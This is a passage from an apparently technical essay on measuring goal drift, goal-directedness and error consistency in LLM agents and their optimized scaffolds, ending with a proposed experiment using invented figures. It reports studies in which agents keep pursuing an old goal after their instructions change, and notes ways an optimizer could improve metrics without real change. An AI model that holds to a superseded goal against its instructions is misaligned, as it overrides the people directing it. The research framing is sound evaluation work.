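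Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. Filling the early part of the record with one repeated token produced much less drift in most cases. When they replaced the agent's earlier actions with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense examples, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour. However, most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. If the explanation is right, an optimizer could reduce drift just by clearing old records from the prompt, without making the modules any more consistent with each other.

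Newer models did better in the same simulation. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure in any model except GPT-4o mini. The newer models then took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across versions of the experiment. In the longest version, most models recognized the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old shares.

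In another experiment, the researchers changed the goal in the instructions partway through a run without announcing it. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. Each trading experiment had only ten runs, and results often varied a lot between them. Experiments with a simulated emergency room suggest that the effect of an inherited record depends heavily on the setting.

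Inherited drift is a particular risk for composite systems because their modules work from each other's output. If the report-writing agent's planner starts collecting newspaper articles that have little to do with the question, the searcher and writer may continue the pattern, even if every module uses a strong model.

### Separating effort from ability

An agent that fails may be pursuing its goal as well as it can. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare its result with what its own abilities would allow:

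GD = (R − R<sub>0</sub>) / (R* − R<sub>0</sub>).

Here R is the agent's average result, R<sub>0</sub> is the result of acting at random, and R* is the predicted result if the agent fully used its abilities. Suppose an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm, the agent reaches 17 cm, and full use of its abilities would give 18 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 2/3.

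To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately. The blocks' heights were uncertain, but a model could improve its estimate by measuring a block repeatedly. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was one step in building a tower than when it was the whole task. In a test of persistence, a tower of 15 blocks collapsed partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up. The models' willingness to rebuild mostly matched their goal-directedness on the other tasks.

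Everitt and colleagues used models without elaborate scaffolds, but their method suits scaffolds well because the modules are ready-made subtasks. If the report-writing agent's checker catches 90% of planted errors when tested alone but only 60% during full runs, the agent is not fully using an ability it has. The cause could be a conflict with the planner or a crowded prompt, so someone still has to read the run records to find out which.

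*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether irrelevant changes affect an agent's route to a goal. The agent used GPT-OSS-20B to move through a grid of walls and open squares. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference, but adding a useless key did. On grids with two equally short routes, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grids without a key. Collecting keys is a useful habit when there is a locked door, and an agent can have that habit as well as a real tendency to reach the goal.

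The researchers also decoded a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with it. Comparing the moves with this map helps distinguish a mistaken belief about where the goal is from a failure to pursue it. In a composite system, the notes file and prompts allow a similar but incomplete check, since the model may also rely on information it never writes down.

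### Consistent and random errors

Running an agent many times on the same task shows whether it keeps making the same mistake. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split errors into a consistent part, bias, and a random part, variance:

error = bias² + variance.

Incoherence is measured here as the share of total error that comes from variance. On multiple-choice questions and software repairs, this share grew as models reasoned longer or took more actions. It was also higher in longer runs than in shorter runs of the same task, although the two groups had similar scores. Larger models had a smaller share on easy questions, but not on the hardest ones.

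An agent's incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, can be misleading in a before-and-after comparison. Suppose bias² and variance are both 0.10 in the original agent, so its incoherence is 50%. If an optimizer cuts bias² to 0.02 and leaves variance unchanged, total error falls from 0.20 to 0.12, but incoherence rises to 83%. Conversely, Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduces variance, so an optimizer could lower incoherence just by adding model calls. Developers should therefore report bias² and variance separately.

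Consistent errors don't show that an agent has a goal either. An agent that always cites the first search result out of habit will make highly consistent errors.

### What the studies tested

| Study | System | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Bare models | Whether the ranking guides sustained work |
| Buchanan and Foster | Bare models giving one-letter answers | The effects of reasoning and of later steps |
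| Mikaelson and colleagues | Bare models giving one-digit answers | Consistent preferences that ignore the stated consequence |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Bare models | Preferences that affect choices other than effort |
| Arike and colleagues, Menon and colleagues | Tool-using agents with hand-written instructions | Conflicts between modules |
| Everitt and colleagues | Models in a simple action loop | Goals other than the stated one |
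| Arghal and colleagues | One model in a simple action loop | Memory and unseen surroundings |
| Hägele and colleagues | Bare models and coding agents | Whether consistent errors serve a goal |

None of these studies compares an agent before and after an optimizer changed its scaffold. The trading simulation comes closest to a scaffold comparison, with its strengthened instructions. Buchanan and Foster trained one model to adopt a chosen attitude to risk, and its later choices matched the target closely. But they trained the preference directly, so their result doesn't show that rewarding a final score would make several modules share a preference.

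### A before-and-after test

A suitable experiment would run the same model in the hand-written scaffold and the optimized one, with the same budget. The tasks should differ from the search set in subject and presentation, to guard against shortcuts. For the report-writing agent, three measurements would test most of the coherence argument's predictions.

The first is the price that each module will pay for accuracy. During a run, the control code offers the planner an extra search, or the checker an extra verification, with a stated cost and a stated gain in the accuracy of the final report. Earlier runs can supply realistic figures. The Thurstonian model then takes the form

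P(accept) = Φ((vg − c) / s),

where g is the gain in percentage points, c is the cost, s measures how much the module's choices vary, and v is the most it will usually pay for one point. The offers should appear in different orders and wordings, because Buchanan and Foster's results suggest that irrelevant features matter most when a choice is close.

Suppose the planner in the hand-written scaffold will spend up to $0.30 to gain a point of accuracy by searching, and the checker will spend up to $0.05 to gain one by checking. The planner will spend $0.28 on a point, while the checker will skip one that costs $0.06. Reversing both decisions would give an equally accurate report for $0.22 less. If a point gained by searching is worth the same as one gained by checking, the agent's choices are worse by its own standards than an available alternative, as in the taxi example.

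If the score is accuracy minus 0.1 for every dollar spent, a percentage point of accuracy adds 0.01, which offsets $0.10 of spending. Strong selection should therefore push both modules' prices towards $0.10 per point. Selection would not favor this price if the score ignored cost, or if the search tasks never offered a point for between $0.05 and $0.30, because the modules' different limits would then never lead to different decisions.

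The second measurement is the number of wasteful cycles per 100 tasks. A cycle is wasteful if the agent spends money and returns the notes file to an earlier state without learning anything. A repeat check that could have found an error isn't wasteful, even if it found none.

The third is persistence when a route is blocked. The developer removes the search engine halfway through a run, leaves a library catalogue, and counts how often the agent still produces a sourced answer. As in Everitt and colleagues' method, the developer also needs to measure the agent's ability, which they can do in other runs that offer only the catalogue from the start. Some runs should have no usable route. An agent that pursues a sourced answer should then stop and report the problem, while one that merely repeats itself will keep searching until it runs out of calls.

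### Telling one goal from several habits

Here are three results such an experiment might produce, with invented figures. Every version of the agent succeeds 80% of the time when it has only the catalogue from the start.

| Measurement | Hand-written scaffold | Optimized, result A | Optimized, result B | Optimized, result C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's price for a point | $0.30 | $0.11 | $0.30 | $0.04 to $0.60, depending on wording |
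| Checker's price for a point | $0.05 | $0.09 | $0.05 | $0.02 to $0.50, depending on wording |
| Wasteful cycles per 100 tasks | 40 | 5 | 5 | 38 |
| Sourced answers after a block | 30% | 70% | 33% | 35% |

Result A is evidence that the agent pursues a single goal. The modules now make trade-offs at similar rates, close to the rate implied by the score, and the agent still achieves most of what its abilities allow after losing its search engine. With 100 blocked runs per scaffold, the standard error of the difference in persistence is about 6.5 percentage points, so a rise from 30% to 70% is very unlikely to be due to chance.

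Result B is better explained by a set of separate habits. The optimizer has removed most of the wasteful cycles, perhaps by limiting how often the checker can delete a source, but the modules still give accuracy different weights and the agent still gives up when its usual route is unavailable. If the developer counted only wasteful cycles, results A and B would look the same.

Result C doesn't suggest that the modules share a trade-off or follow a set of habits. They don't trade accuracy against other things at a stable rate, and their behaviour isn't regular enough to count as habits. The small changes in cycles and persistence are within the range expected from chance.

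Even with result A, the agreement could have come from the proposer's own understanding rather than from selection. To distinguish the two, the developer would also have to test a scaffold from a search that accepts every working edit.

The optimizer might also have produced result A by writing "pay up to $0.10 for a point" into both prompts and adding a rule to use the catalogue when the search engine fails. To check for this, the developer could test the agent with a different kind of block, such as a catalogue that returns only French sources, and offer accuracy in exchange for time instead of money. If the planner will wait up to ten minutes for a point of accuracy but the checker will wait only one minute, the agent could produce equally accurate reports sooner by searching less and checking more. The shared price would then be only a rule about dollars, and the two modules would still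 value accuracy differently.
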